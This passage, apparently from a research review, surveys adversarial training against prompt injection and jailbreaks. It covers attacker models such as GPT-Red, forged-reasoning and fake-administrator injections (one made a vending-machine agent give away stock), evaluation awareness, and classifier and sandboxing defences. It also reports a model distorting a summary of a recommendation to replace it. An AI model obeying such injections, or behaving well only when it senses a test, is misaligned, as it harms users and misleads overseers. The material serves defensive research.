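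This experiment had no attacker, so it isn't evidence about adversarial training itself. It also isn't evidence that reinforcement learning creates the problem on its own. After the same training, a control model without the implanted traits showed no such behaviour in two of the three tasks, and only some in the third. But the control had also received much less fine-tuning, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the traits from that of the extra fine-tuning.

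Mitrani Hadida and colleagues chose the traits because they expected this behaviour to follow from them, and worded each task partly to make the relevant reasoning common. The result reproduced fully on one other model, Qwen3.8-27B, partly on a larger Qwen model, and not at all on the Nemotron models. Each run lasted only 20 steps, and in some runs the gap had begun to shrink by the end. The effect also did not spread to every kind of hidden behaviour. In a separate test, the model had to summarise a recommendation to replace it, and it distorted the summary in 13% of cases before reinforcement learning and in 4.5% to 11% afterwards.

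### Recognising a test

A model could also hide a fault from its developers without a secret trigger, if it behaved well whenever it recognised a test. Researchers call this ability to recognise tests "evaluation awareness". If safety training increased it, test results might improve partly because the model had become better at recognising tests.

Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, looked for this awareness in the activations of six open models. They compared activations on paired prompts that differed only in whether they mentioned a real user or an evaluator, then checked whether the difference also separated benchmark questions from real conversations. In every model, it did so better than chance in at least one layer. But the benchmark questions and conversations also differed in topic and style, which may explain part of the separation.

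Two of the models, from the Olmo 3 family, have public checkpoints from each stage of training. The internal signal was already present in the base models, before any training as an assistant. It became clearer during supervised fine-tuning and then stayed roughly stable. Heidari and colleagues also had another model judge how often the replies showed any sign of test awareness, including weak or ambiguous ones. These are the percentages:

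| Training stage | Olmo3-7B | Olmo3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 3.7 | 3.4 |
| Preference training | 2.5 | 3.8 |
| Reasoning model | 3.2 | 6.1 |

More reinforcement learning may raise the rate further. In *Tracing Eval-Awareness Emergence Through Training of OLMo 3*, Bharadwaj and Kirk (2026) compared two versions of the 32-billion-parameter reasoning model that differed only in about three extra weeks of reinforcement learning, and found that stated test awareness roughly doubled with the extra training. They caution that the result may not carry over to frontier models, which are trained quite differently. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) found a related increase in how much OpenAI's o3 line of models reasoned about how a task would be graded.

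These results don't show that safety training is responsible. Supervised fine-tuning teaches a model much more than safety, and the extra weeks of reinforcement learning on Olmo used the same data as before. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) found that size matters too, across several model families. To isolate the effect of adversarial training, researchers would have to train the same model with and without the attacks and compare how well each version recognises tests.

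Whatever leads a model to recognise that it is being tested, that recognition can distort safety results. Bharadwaj and Kirk cite work by Goodfire, an interpretability company, and the UK AI Security Institute, which found that models' stated awareness of being tested inflates their measured safety. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) cites a similar result from Anthropic. When Anthropic altered Claude Sonnet 4.5's activations to reduce this stated awareness, the model in some cases became more likely to misbehave in scenarios designed to tempt it.

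Developers also can't rule out the problem by searching a model's written reasoning for remarks about tests, because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. Heidari and colleagues found almost no relation between the internal signal on a prompt and what the model wrote in response.

### What a fresh test can reveal

A model may do well on familiar tests because it overfitted to them, or because it can tell tests from real use and pursues different aims in each. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that the model's behaviour in those tests cannot show which explanation is correct. The developer therefore needs tests that differ from the attacks used in training, and their value depends on how likely they are to expose the remaining fault.

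Suppose that a fault is either gone or still present but hidden. Let q be the chance that one fresh test sets it off if it is still there. If n independent tests all come back clean, then

$$\frac{P(\text{hidden})}{P(\text{gone})}\;\text{after testing}\;=\;\frac{P(\text{hidden})}{P(\text{gone})}\;\text{before testing}\;\times(1-q)^n$$

If training has narrowed a model's fault so that the training attacks no longer trigger it, the model passes all of them and q is zero for those attacks. Those passes leave the odds unchanged, even if the ASR has fallen from 90% to zero. If fresh tests each have a 1% chance of reaching the fault, 300 clean results cut the odds to about a twentieth of their previous value. If that chance is one in a million, 300 clean results barely change the odds.

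Fresh tests are therefore good at exposing a weakness that many similar prompts can exploit, such as a tendency to comply with harmful requests phrased in the past tense, but poor at finding a secret trigger. The formula also assumes that the tests are independent, so 300 rewordings of one attack may provide little more evidence than a single test.

For this reason, a developer should hold back whole families of attack from training. A random sample would share templates with the training attacks, so a model could pass the test by recognising the templates. The developer also shouldn't use the held-back attacks to choose between checkpoints or adjust the recipe, because this may select a model whose faults those particular tests miss. Once the results have influenced training, the next version needs new tests. Ziegler and colleagues' measure of attacker time partly meets this need, because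 people search for new failures in the finished model instead of replaying old attacks.

Planting a fault can also help check a training recipe. One team can plant it in a copy of the model and keep the trigger secret while another team applies adversarial training. The first team then tests the trigger, and tests it again after further ordinary training, since the Llama experiments showed that a suppressed fault can return. If the fault survives, the recipe can't be relied on to remove hidden faults. Its disappearance would be weaker evidence that the recipe works, because a fault planted in another way might have survived.

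## Reports from developers of deployed models

Most of the experiments described so far used small open models and short training runs. Companies that develop widely used models train for longer and on far more varied tasks, and they lose customers if a model starts refusing ordinary work. Their reports are the main evidence of what adversarial training does at that scale. OpenAI's account of GPT-Red is the most detailed, although it includes no figures for some of its claims.

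### How GPT-Red and its opponents train

Wallace and colleagues trained GPT-Red by turning ordinary tasks into contests between an attacker and a defender. Suppose the defender is searching a user's mailbox for a refund policy. The training system stops the defender just before it reads an email. The system then shows the attacker the user's request and the original email, and gives the attacker a goal, such as getting the defender to send a secret key to an outside server.

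The attacker saves a draft of its attack in a file and passes it to a tool, which runs the defender with the draft in place. The tool returns what the defender did, feedback from judge models and often the probability the defender gave each token. The attacker can revise the draft and try again, or write a short program that tests many variants at once. Only its final submission counts. If automatic checks find that the attack breaks the threat model's limits, the attacker gets no reward. Otherwise the defender continues its task, reading the altered email. The training algorithm rewards the attacker for reaching its goal and the defender for resisting while completing the user's task, then updates both models.

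Wallace and colleagues found that, even without training, an attacker broke more tasks when each draft could build on the last than when it wrote the same number of independent drafts. This advantage grew with the number of drafts.

They then studied the training in smaller controlled runs, using tasks from IH-Challenge. The attacks were direct prompt injections, in which a lower-priority message, often the user's, is written to make the model break its developer's instructions. The attacker's success rate dipped whenever the defender learned to resist a strategy, and the attacker then switched to another. Crude attempts to override the instructions appeared early, while attacks that imitate the defender's reasoning appeared only later.

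An attacker in such a contest could cycle through strategies, forgetting old ones as it learns new ones. To check for this, the researchers tested saved versions of the attacker against saved versions of the defender. Later attackers did better than earlier ones against almost every version of the defender. Attackers trained alone became good mainly at beating the defender they had trained against, and were more likely to settle on a few strategies.

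The controlled runs also compared three ways of supplying the defender with attacks. One attacker was a fixed model that wrote attacks from a prompt, another was a fixed model that could also test its drafts, and the third learned alongside the defender. The defender trained against the learning attacker improved fastest at resisting new direct injections and ended up the most resistant. This agrees with what Liu and colleagues found on much smaller models. The comparison is the closest thing to a controlled experiment in OpenAI's account, but it covers only resistance to attack, so it can't show whether the three defenders differed in how often they refused harmless requests.

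### One opponent or many

In OpenAI's early runs with one defender, the attacker settled on a narrow class of strategies, probably because repeating whatever beat its only opponent earned the full reward. With several defenders, each good at resisting different attacks, no single strategy beats them all, so the attacker does better by probing each opponent for its weakness.

Wallace and colleagues tested this by training an early version of GPT-Red against nine defenders with fixed weights. They took the attacks it had found against each one and replayed them against the other eight. The attacks did not always work on the new targets, which the researchers take as a sign that GPT-Red had tailored them to the original ones.

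That is reasonable evidence of tailoring but weaker evidence of variety, since an attack can fail on a second model because of its wording even if its strategy would have worked. Wallace and colleagues give no figures for how narrow the attacks became with one defender. They judged the finished GPT-Red to be highly diverse by reading samples, and did not publish a count of distinct strategies like those in the PIPETTE and AutoPI studies.

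Some of OpenAI's test sets suggest that individual runs still tended to specialise. One comes from an attacker that specialised in imitating the defender's reasoning, another from one that specialised in fake conversations containing new instructions, and a third from one that used odd formatting, mixed languages and special characters. Developers may find it easier to get varied attacks by pooling several such runs than by making one run produce every kind.

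The choice of defenders also limits what the attacker can learn. For the final run, OpenAI used its own past models, up to and including GPT-5.5. An attack that fails against all of them gets no reward, even if it would work on the next model. More varied defenders make such a miss less likely, but models from one company may share the same strengths.

### What GPT-5.6 gained

In OpenAI's announcement, Wallace and colleagues explain that they finished training GPT-Red before using it to generate injections for GPT-5.6, the model they were hardening. GPT-5.6 was not among the models GPT-Red trained against, so GPT-Red's weights never adapted to it. If the training created a new weakness in GPT-5.6, GPT-Red could find it by trying out drafts, but it could not learn over many rounds to exploit it.

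The researchers kept some material back for testing. They ranked GPT-Red's attacks by how often each one succeeded against a defender, trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and tested it on the stronger half. They also left out one dataset from each broad area, such as web search, and the whole area of agentic coding, in which the model works on software with powerful tools. These are the main results, some of which OpenAI's announcement gives for the version called GPT-5.6 Sol:

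| Test | How the attacks relate to training | Result for GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-Red's direct injections | Same attacker | 0.05% succeeded |
| Attacks that imitate the model's reasoning | Family already known to OpenAI | 95.9% resisted, compared with 5.2% for GPT-5.1 |
| GPT-Red in scenarios from a public competition | Same attacker, new scenarios | Under 4% of attempts succeeded |
| Human attacks from that competition | Different attackers, fixed text | None succeeded, after correction of one grading error |
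| Stronger attacks, datasets and areas left out of training | Harder attacks or new tasks | Between just over 50% and 89% resisted, depending on the test |

The last row is a better guide to unfamiliar conditions than the first, which on its own would suggest that OpenAI had almost solved the problem. The failure rates in the last row are much higher. Wallace and colleagues warn that ambiguous tasks and grading errors sometimes keep any model from scoring 100%, so not all of those failures are successful attacks. Even so, the gap between 0.05% and the failure rates in the last row shows how much a robustness figure depends on the choice of test.

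The tests in the last row differ from the training in two ways. New datasets and the coding tasks change the setting, which is useful evidence for a developer who can't foresee every use of an agent. The stronger half of GPT-Red's attacks are harder to resist, but they may use the same strategies as the weaker half, so resisting them doesn't show that the model would resist a strategy GPT-Red never found.

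Human attackers are a check on that, but the human attacks in the table were replays that competitors had written for earlier models and could not revise against GPT-5.6. When GPT-Red could revise its attacks in the competition's scenarios, it still succeeded in a small share of attempts. That test left out the safeguards that OpenAI places around the model, so real attackers should find the whole system harder to break.

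With a success rate just under 4%, the risk from a persistent attacker depends on how the successes are spread across scenarios. If every attempt had an independent 4% chance of success, 20 attempts would give a 56% chance of at least one success. If GPT-Red instead always succeeded in 4% of the scenarios and never in the others, repeating an attempt wouldn't help it. The average would be the same in both cases, but the developer would need to respond differently to each.

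### Did OpenAI guess the right attacks?

GPT-Red is a strong attacker within the scenarios it is given. Against GPT-5.1, it found a successful attack in 84% of the competition's scenarios, while the human competitors succeeded in 13%. GPT-5.5, which did not have GPT-Red's training, did about as well as the humans when it wrote a single attack, and better when it could test its drafts. Testing drafts therefore accounts for part of GPT-Red's lead, and its training accounts for more.

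In another test, GPT-Red and GPT-5.5 tried to get a coding agent to leak data in ten scenarios. They made similar progress on the easy ones, but then GPT-5.5 stalled while GPT-Red kept finding attacks. Wallace and colleagues caution that people may still find classes of attack, or whole scenarios, that GPT-Red misses.

In one attack, a forged note imitates a model's reasoning, and an agent that reads it may treat it as a conclusion it has already reached. In MIT Technology Review's *Meet GPT-Red* (2026), Chris Choquette-Choo, one of GPT-Red's creators, compared this to telling someone that 1 + 1 = 3 and that they have already verified it. OpenAI's researchers had not seen the attack before GPT-Red's automated search found it, but a separate group, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, discovered it at about the same time. GPT-5.6 now resists nearly all of OpenAI's examples of the attack. It is encouraging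 that GPT-Red found an attack outsiders also knew, but we can't infer from one match how many others it has missed.

GPT-Red also successfully attacked a live AI agent that operates a vending machine for Andon Labs in OpenAI's office. After practising only on a simulated copy, GPT-Red got the live agent to cut an expensive item's price to $0.50, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for $0.50, and cancel another customer's order. It used forged details to make its message appear to come from an administrator. This is good evidence that attacks found in a simulation can work outside it. However, the simulation closely copied the real agent, and a developer who doesn't know how customers will deploy a model can't build such a close copy for each of them.

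OpenAI's GPT-Red has had less training on attacks that use images, attacks spread over several turns of conversation, and jailbreaks. Its success with text injections is therefore a poor basis for assuming similar protection against these attacks.

### The effect on ordinary tasks

In OpenAI's announcement, Wallace and colleagues describe tests of general ability and over-refusal, and conclude that all normal capabilities remain unaffected. They give no scores for either kind of test, so readers can't tell whether "unaffected" means no change or a change OpenAI considered too small to matter.

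The training design gives some reason to believe these claims. Defenders earn rewards for finishing the user's task as well as for resisting the injection, and the tasks come from OpenAI's ordinary training material. The GPT-5.6 run also included a wide range of tasks unrelated to attacks. These features protect well against the refusal shortcut described earlier. But in the IH-Challenge experiment, which also had a well-designed reward, GPT-5-Mini kept its science score while its chat answers won fewer comparisons against those of an older model. A broad claim about capabilities could miss that kind of loss.

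The attackers also found faults in the grading. In one example, the developer's instructions ban emojis, symbols and pictograms, and the user asks for a reply in Chinese. The grading program counts the Chinese characters as a violation, so the attacker wins with a reasonable request. Wallace and colleagues describe ambiguous cases like this as a common trick among their attackers. If such cases stay in the training data, training will discourage the defender from answering in Chinese, and a stronger attacker will find more cases like it. A developer should therefore read a sample of the successful attacks before training on them, and discard those in which the defender did nothing wrong.

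OpenAI filters out two kinds of false success among jailbreaks. It rejects attacks where the prompt already contains the harmful material and the model only has to translate or reformat it, because the user learns nothing new from the answer. It also rejects prompts that don't look like plausible conversations. This second filter keeps training closer to real use, but it depends on OpenAI's idea of what a real attacker would type.

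A model can also learn to judge text by where it appears. Injection training puts the hostile text in tool results and files, so a model could fit the data by ignoring any command that comes from a tool. That rule fails on harmless setup files. It also offers no protection when a user pastes a stranger's email containing a planted command into their message and asks for a summary, because the command then has the user's authority. In principle, training could make this case worse if the model learned to trust the user's message more as it learned to trust tools less. The injection settings that Wallace and colleagues describe cover web pages, emails, calendars, function results, local files and images, but not hostile text that the user has pasted. A developer should test pasted text before and after training, with both hostile and harmless commands in it.

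### Google DeepMind's reports on Gemini

*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Google DeepMind, 2025) describes how the company tests Gemini against instructions planted in untrusted data, which could lead the model to mishandle a user's data or permissions. The Gemini models it covers are now out of date.

Such tests are more informative if the attacks are adaptive, because a trained model may have learned to resist only old attack texts and others much like them. A developer who measured only fixed attacks could therefore report a large and real improvement, yet know little about what a determined attacker could do.

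Google DeepMind called Gemini 2.5 its most secure model family to date in *Advancing Gemini's security safeguards* (2025). That claim compares the family only with earlier Gemini models, so the best attack could still succeed often.

If a developer uses the same attack algorithms in training and testing, the tests don't measure whether the protection extends to other algorithms. Even a known kind of search, run again against the hardened model, may produce new text that works, so a defender can know the attacker's method without knowing what text it will produce next.

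Adaptive testing can also make a model look more robust than it is. In the Google test of Gemini 3.8 Flash described earlier, a general attacker did worse than one limited to a single technique, even though the general attacker could have used that technique too. OpenAI's result of under 4% in the competition's scenarios also comes from one general attacker. Tests with attackers restricted to single techniques would show whether GPT-Red has similar gaps.

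### Anthropic's results

Wallace and colleagues cite Anthropic's documentation for Claude Sonnet 4.5 as an example of reinforcement learning that rewards a model for resisting malicious inputs. Anthropic has since published attack success rates for a later model, Claude Opus 5. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, no attack succeeded against its browser agent in 129 test scenarios. In a more general test by the security firm Gray Swan, the success rate after 15 attempts was 2.0%, compared with 5.5% for the earlier Opus 4.8.

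Zero successes in 129 scenarios is a strong result, but it doesn't show that the true rate is zero. If the scenarios were a random sample of the attacks that browser agents meet, a true rate as high as 2.3% would still produce no successes about one time in 20. The scenarios were chosen by hand, so even the 2.3% limit applies only to the kinds of attack in the test. The Gray Swan figures are more informative in that they cover repeated attempts and come from a test designed by another company.

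Neither result measures the effect of adversarial training. Anthropic tested the browser agent in its own software, where other safeguards may also have stopped attacks. The improvement from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5 may come from better general reasoning, training on attacks, or both.

### Tests by outside attackers

Outsiders need to test a developer's claim of a low attack success rate. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, October 2025) shows that stronger adaptive attacks can get past defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. The attacker has an advantage because the defender has to settle on a defence before releasing it, and the attacker can then study that defence and revise the attack.

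Genetic search succeeded against Meta-SecAlign, one of the training methods in the ReTA study, about seven times as often as fixed templates did, although the two tests used different tasks. A defender who looked only at the template results would have greatly underestimated how vulnerable the method was to search.

These results don't show how often attacks would succeed against GPT-5.6 or Claude Opus 5, which came later. Meta-SecAlign is an older defence on a small open model and trains on hand-designed injections, whereas OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 on attacks from a model that tests and revises its drafts. The lesson about testing still applies to the newer models, and OpenAI accepts it. Wallace and colleagues cite Nasr and colleagues' work when they explain why training on a limited set of attacks leaves models open to adaptive ones. Milad Nasr is also one of GPT-Red's developers, and he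 and Choquette-Choo also worked on Google DeepMind's report. The company reports therefore share some expertise, which probably improves the attacks but makes the reports less independent of one another.

### What self-reports leave out

The most important missing evidence is a comparison with a copy of the same production model that went through the same training without the attacks. OpenAI instead compares GPT-5.6 with GPT-5.1, which had other robustness training and differs from GPT-5.6 in many ways. OpenAI also reports that GPT-5.6 Sol fails its hardest direct-injection test a sixth as often as the company's best production model from four months earlier, but that earlier model had probably trained on attacks from a forerunner of GPT-Red. According to the paper, OpenAI began using these forerunners with GPT-5.2, while the announcement gives GPT-5.3, so it is unclear which model was the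 last trained without them.

I still think the adversarial training caused much of the improvement. GPT-Red could break OpenAI's earlier models up to GPT-5.5, and its success rate fell sharply on the first model trained with its finished attacks. A general improvement in reasoning is less likely to have had such a large effect on this attacker. But without an otherwise identical model trained without the attacks, nobody outside OpenAI can say how much of the gain came from them, or whether they caused small losses that other improvements concealed. If GPT-5.6 gained five points on some test from better general training and lost two from adversarial training, OpenAI would see only a three-point gain.

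Training a second full model without the attacks, for comparison, would require another production run. A developer could get most of the benefit by briefly training two copies of a late checkpoint on the same tasks, one with the attacks and one without. Comparing the copies on ordinary skill, over-refusal and resistance to several families of attack would isolate the effect of the attacks.

Outsiders also can't inspect most of the attacks. OpenAI publishes examples but sensibly keeps GPT-Red internal, so that its capabilities don't reach malicious users. As a result, nobody else can check how many strategies the training attacks contain or how closely the tests resemble those attacks. The experiments on transfer showed that both strongly affect what a low attack rate means. A developer could let an independent tester examine the attacks privately, or publish the number of attacks that use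 each strategy without releasing their text.

Failed runs are the hardest to learn about. Wallace and colleagues mention that their early single-defender attackers often collapsed onto a few strategies, which is more than many developers disclose, but they don't report how many runs they tried or abandoned. A company could discard nine damaged models before the tenth worked and publish the same results as a company whose first recipe worked. The public record shows that adversarial training can work in a production model, but not how often a large run goes wrong.

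## Decision analysis: when adoption is justified

Adversarial training usually reduces successful attacks but makes the model somewhat less useful for ordinary work. Whether it is justified depends on how often attacks will come, how much harm each successful attack does, and how much ordinary work the trained model will fail to do. A blind defender can measure the last of these before release but has to estimate the other two.

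### A break-even rule

The rule below is only an illustration and doesn't come from the literature. Let q be the share of tasks in which someone attacks the agent. Let H be the average harm of a hijack, counted in completed tasks, so that with H = 100 one hijack cancels the value of 100 completed tasks. Training pays if

$$q\,H\,(A_0-A_1)\;>\;(1-q)\,(U_0-U_1)$$

A₀ and A₁ are the attack success rates (ASR) before and after training, and U₀ and U₁ are the shares of clean tasks completed before and after. The left side is the harm avoided per task, and the right side is the ordinary work lost per task. Doubling H roughly halves the attack rate above which training is justified, and doubling the loss of usefulness roughly doubles that rate. If training doesn't reduce usefulness, it is justified at any attack rate as long as the ASR falls.

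In the PIPETTE experiments, Qwen3-4B's worst-case attack success rate after reinforcement learning was 27.5% when it trained on RL-Hammer's attacks and 47.5% when it trained on PISmith's.

He and colleagues don't report the untrained agent's worst-case ASR under the same three test attacks. But fixed attacks had already hijacked it on all 40 test tasks, so its starting rate on them is 100% by selection. The table uses that figure:

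| Comparison | Clean tasks lost (points) | Fall in ASR (points) | Break-even q, H = 100 | Break-even q, H = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RL-Hammer agent against no training | 7.22 | 72.5 | 0.1% | 1% |
| PISmith agent against no training | 1.04 | 52.5 | 0.02% | 0.2% |
| RL-Hammer agent against PISmith agent | 6.18 | 20.0 | 0.3% | 3% |

If a hijack does as much harm as 100 completed tasks do good, the RL-Hammer agent is a better choice than the untrained one once attackers target about one task in 1,000. It is a better choice than the other trained agent, PISmith, only above about three in 1,000, because below that rate the PISmith agent's greater usefulness outweighs its weaker resistance to hijacking.

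The agent fine-tuned on PISmith's attacks lost 8.25 points on clean tasks, about one more than the RL-Hammer agent, but its worst-case ASR was only 12.5%. It is therefore the better of the two agents above a threshold of about 0.07%. The RL-Hammer agent is never the best of the three options, although it easily passes the test when compared only with no training. Developers should compare training recipes with one another as well as with no training.

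The 100% starting rate makes training look more effective than it was, because it counts a task as hijacked if any one of several fixed attacks worked, while the rates after training are for the single most successful attack. If the best single attack had hijacked the untrained agent on 60% of the tasks, the first two break-even rates at H = 100 would rise to about 0.2% and 0.08%. The comparison between the two trained agents wouldn't change. The utility figures are also rough, since 7.22 points is seven tasks out of 97.

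An attack should count toward q only if it is as strong as the attacks in the test. Two of the three test attacks could make about 250 attempts per task. An old injection copied into thousands of emails is much weaker, so counting each copy as a full attack would overstate the benefit of training.

### Training costs and interrupted work

A fuller version of the rule includes the cost of training and what happens to the user's task during an attack:

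$$q\big[H(A_0-A_1)+(V_1-V_0)\big]\;>\;(1-q)(U_0-U_1)+\frac{K}{N}$$

V₀ and V₁ are the shares of users' tasks that the agent completes under attack, before and after training. K is the total downside of training, measured in completed tasks, and N is the number of tasks the model will handle before it is replaced.

Reinforcement learning on PIPETTE's own attacks lowered Qwen3-4B's performance on clean tasks by 2.07 points. It also cut ChatInject's success rate by 42.62 points and raised the share of users' tasks completed under that attack by 13.58 points. Ignoring training costs, the break-even rate is the share of tasks that must be attacked for the training's benefits to equal its harm. If a hijack does 100 times as much harm as a failed task (H = 100), that rate is about 0.05%, with or without counting the gain in completed tasks. If the two are equally harmful (H = 1), counting that gain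 lowers the rate from 4.6% to 3.6%. The gain in completed tasks therefore matters to the decision mainly when hijacks do little harm.

The full PIPETTE method had no measured loss on clean tasks, so adopting it is justified under the rule at any attack rate high enough to cover K/N. Improving the training recipe can therefore matter more than estimating q more accurately.

Whether K/N matters depends on how many tasks the model will perform. Suppose, for illustration, that training costs as much as a million completed tasks are worth. This adds 0.1 points to the cost side if the model performs a billion tasks, but 10 points if it performs ten million, which is more than the RL-Hammer agent lost in usefulness. A small developer may therefore do better to start from an open model that someone else has already hardened.

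### When the attack rate is unknown

A developer who can't estimate q can still compare options at several possible values. The table below gives the loss per 10,000 tasks at H = 100, counting both hijacks and lost ordinary work. The expected loss uses illustrative probabilities of 60% for q = 0.01%, 35% for q = 0.1% and 5% for q = 1%.

| Option | q = 0.01% | q = 0.1% | q = 1% | Expected loss | Largest regret |
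|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 910 | 7,933 |
| Reinforcement learning on PISmith's attacks | 151 | 579 | 4,853 | 536 | 2,786 |
| Fine-tuning on PISmith's attacks | 837 | 949 | 2,067 | 938 | 737 |

An option's regret is how much more it loses than the best option at the attack rate that actually occurs. At q = 0.01%, for example, fine-tuning loses 837 and no training loses 100, so fine-tuning has a regret of 737. The minimax regret rule picks the option whose largest regret is smallest.

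The rules disagree here. Reinforcement learning has the lowest expected loss, but fine-tuning has the smallest worst-case loss and the smallest maximum regret. The worst-case and regret rules ignore how likely each attack rate is, so their results depend mostly on the highest rate in the table. Expected loss also favours fine-tuning once the probability of a 1% attack rate exceeds about 17%, if the other two probabilities stay in proportion. A developer who considers a 17% probability plausible has a reasonable case for fine-tuning, the stronger defence.

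### When the attack mix is unknown

Training can also lower the success rate of one attack and raise that of another. With several families of attack, the left side of the rule becomes a sum:

$$\sum_k q_k H_k\,(A_{0,k}-A_{1,k})$$

Each family k has its own frequency, harm and success rates. A family that training has made more effective counts as a negative term.

The pilot experiment for ReTA described earlier is an example. Training lowered the average ASR over five attack templates and the ASR of genetic search, but raised InjecAgent's and cost 12.4 points on clean tasks. With q = 1% and H = 100, the losses per 1,000 tasks are:

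| Option | Equal mix of five templates | Genetic search only | InjecAgent only | Largest loss | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 333 | 575 | 257 | 575 | 52 |
| Training | 319 | 523 | 430 | 523 | 173 |

The worst-case rule favours training, because genetic search does the most damage to both agents and training reduces that damage. Minimax regret favours not training, because training does badly if most of the attacks are like InjecAgent's. If all three mixes are equally likely, expected loss is also lower without training (388, compared with 424 with it). The success rates come from different sets of tasks, so these figures illustrate the method and shouldn't guide a real choice about this model.

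Expected loss, calculated with rough probabilities, is usually the most sensible guide for a service that handles many similar tasks. The worst-case rule suits a system that cannot tolerate even one bad period. Regret is a useful check on both because it shows when a defence that does well against the most damaging attack creates a new weakness elsewhere. All three rules, like the worst-case reweighting of training examples described earlier, cover only the attacks that the developer has listed.

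### When to learn about the threat first

Learning more about q is valuable only if it could change the decision. Of the three options in the table of attack rates, at H = 100, not training is best when q is below about 0.02%, reinforcement learning on PISmith's attacks is best between there and about 0.2%, and fine-tuning is best above that. A developer who is confident that q lies between 0.5% and 5% can therefore choose fine-tuning without a more precise estimate.

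With the probabilities in that table, a developer who knew q exactly could always pick the best option. The expected loss would then be 366 per 10,000 tasks, compared with 536 for the best choice without knowing q. Information about q is therefore worth at most 170 completed tasks per 10,000, or 17,000 over a million. An investigation that costs more than those tasks are worth isn't justified, and the limit is lower in practice because real investigations never give perfect knowledge.

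A developer can estimate q by inspecting a random sample of tasks for attacks. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.02%, they would need to inspect about 15,000 tasks and find no attacks. Reviewers may miss attacks, and attackers may take more interest in the agent once it can move money.

Running the untrained agent during the investigation costs an expected 374 more per 10,000 tasks than running the agent trained by reinforcement learning. The developer can avoid this cost by releasing the trained agent first and deciding about the stronger defence later, a delay that is much easier to justify with some protection already in place.

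### Screening inputs and outputs

A developer can also leave the model's weights unchanged and screen its exchanges with a classifier. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's system for blocking jailbreaks about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A probe that uses very little compute reads the protected model's activations during every exchange. When the probe flags an exchange as suspicious, a small language model reads the prompt and the answer together. The system combines the two scores to decide whether to block the exchange.

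In a month-long trial on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe passed 5.5% of exchanges to the second stage, and the system flagged 0.05% for refusal. Even if all the flagged exchanges were harmless, the loss is less than a hundredth of what the RL-Hammer agent lost on clean tasks. The system needs only 3.5% of the computation of Anthropic's previous generation of classifiers. The first published version added 23% to the computation needed to run the model, so if the previous generation added about the same, the new system adds less than 1%.

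Testers spent about 1,700 hours attacking the new system. In 198,000 attempts, they found one attack that drew detailed answers to more than five of the eight target questions, and none that worked on all eight. Testers found five such weaknesses in an earlier two-stage version in 569,000 attempts. At that rate, 198,000 attempts would be expected to reveal 1.7, so finding one doesn't show that the new system is more robust. Using automated tools and considerable effort, expert attackers outside the bounty programme found jailbreaks that worked across the target questions on the earlier version.

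This classifier covers one narrow area of harm, in which few users have a legitimate need for what it blocks. Prompt injections are harder to screen out because the agent still needs the rest of the document that contains them. He et al. tested PromptGuard, a classifier that discards any document it flags. On Qwen3-4B, it cut ChatInject's success rate from 46.19% to 0.24%, but it also cut the share of users' tasks completed under that attack from 31.90% to 16.19%. Another classifier, PIGuard, cut the average attack success rate over five fixed attacks from 33.29% to 3.33% with no loss on clean tasks, though it did less well on a second benchmark.

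A lightweight filter reduces the value of training. If PIGuard has already cut the ASR to 3.33%, training can lower it by at most another 3.33 points. Training that reduces usefulness by 7.22 points would then break even at an attack rate of about 2% with H = 100, instead of 0.1%. Adaptive attacks would probably get past the filter more often than fixed ones, which would make training more valuable. The developer should therefore measure the benefit of training with the other defences switched on and the attacker free to adapt to all of them.

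Filters with the same attack success rate can differ greatly in how much utility they preserve. In *The Devil is in the Context* (2026), attacks in newly generated injection cases succeeded 17.5% of the time without a defence, and 7.5% of the time with either PromptArmor or a filter built on DeBERTa, a small language model. Utility was 90% with PromptArmor and 40% with the DeBERTa filter. Attacks also succeeded 17.5% of the time against SecAlign 70B, a model trained to resist injections. This doesn't show that its training had no effect, because SecAlign is a different model from the undefended one.

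*CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) cites two earlier comparisons, each covering nine defences, in which no single defence was best against every attack. Its procedure first drops defences that damage usefulness too much, then tests combinations of the rest from different stages, such as an input filter with an output filter. That order makes sense for a blind defender, who can measure damage to ordinary work more reliably than resistance to future attacks.

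### Responding after the first breach

Another option is to watch for successful attacks and fix each weakness quickly. Some evidence comes from *What Victims Take Away* (2026), a study of players who maintain defences against prompt injection and attack each other's defences. After a breach, later attacks from the same family succeeded 55% of the time if the player had not changed the defence, and less often if they had. The comparison covers 203 breaches. Players chose whether to respond, so other differences between them may explain part of the effect.

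In those 203 cases, the median time from breach to changed defence was 16.8 hours, a tenth of a week. If attackers used a new method at a steady rate for a week, a complete fix after 16.8 hours would prevent 90% of the harm. But the owner has to notice the breach first, and owners showed recorded activity within seven days after only 27% of breaches.

Rapid response suits frequent attacks that do modest, reversible damage. It has an advantage over blind training because it doesn't require developers to guess future attack methods. It offers little protection against a rare attack that would be disastrous the first time it succeeded, or one that steals data without leaving a trace.

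### Limits outside the model

Some designs limit what a model can do if text fools it. In CaMeL, one model receives only the user's request and writes a program to carry it out. A second model reads the untrusted documents but can't use tools. An interpreter runs the program, tracks where each value came from, and blocks forbidden uses of untrusted values. The developer still has to decide which actions to restrict, but doesn't have to predict how an attacker will word an attack.

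Xu, Liu and Nakayama (2026), in *CapLite*, tested CaMeL and three similar designs on 15 open models with 1.7 to 35 billion parameters, and added a design of their own. These are averages over the models under one fixed attack. The last column applies the break-even rule:

| Design | Clean tasks completed (%) | ASR (%) | Tokens per task (thousands) | Break-even q, H = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.4 | 16.66 | 28.0 | – |
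| Progent | 43.8 | 4.85 | 63.4 | 1.3% |
| IPIGuard | 40.1 | 3.12 | 60.5 | 1.4% |
| DRIFT | 35.7 | 1.54 | 28.1 | 1.5% |
| CaMeL | 24.9 | 0.14 | 93.7 | 2.0% |
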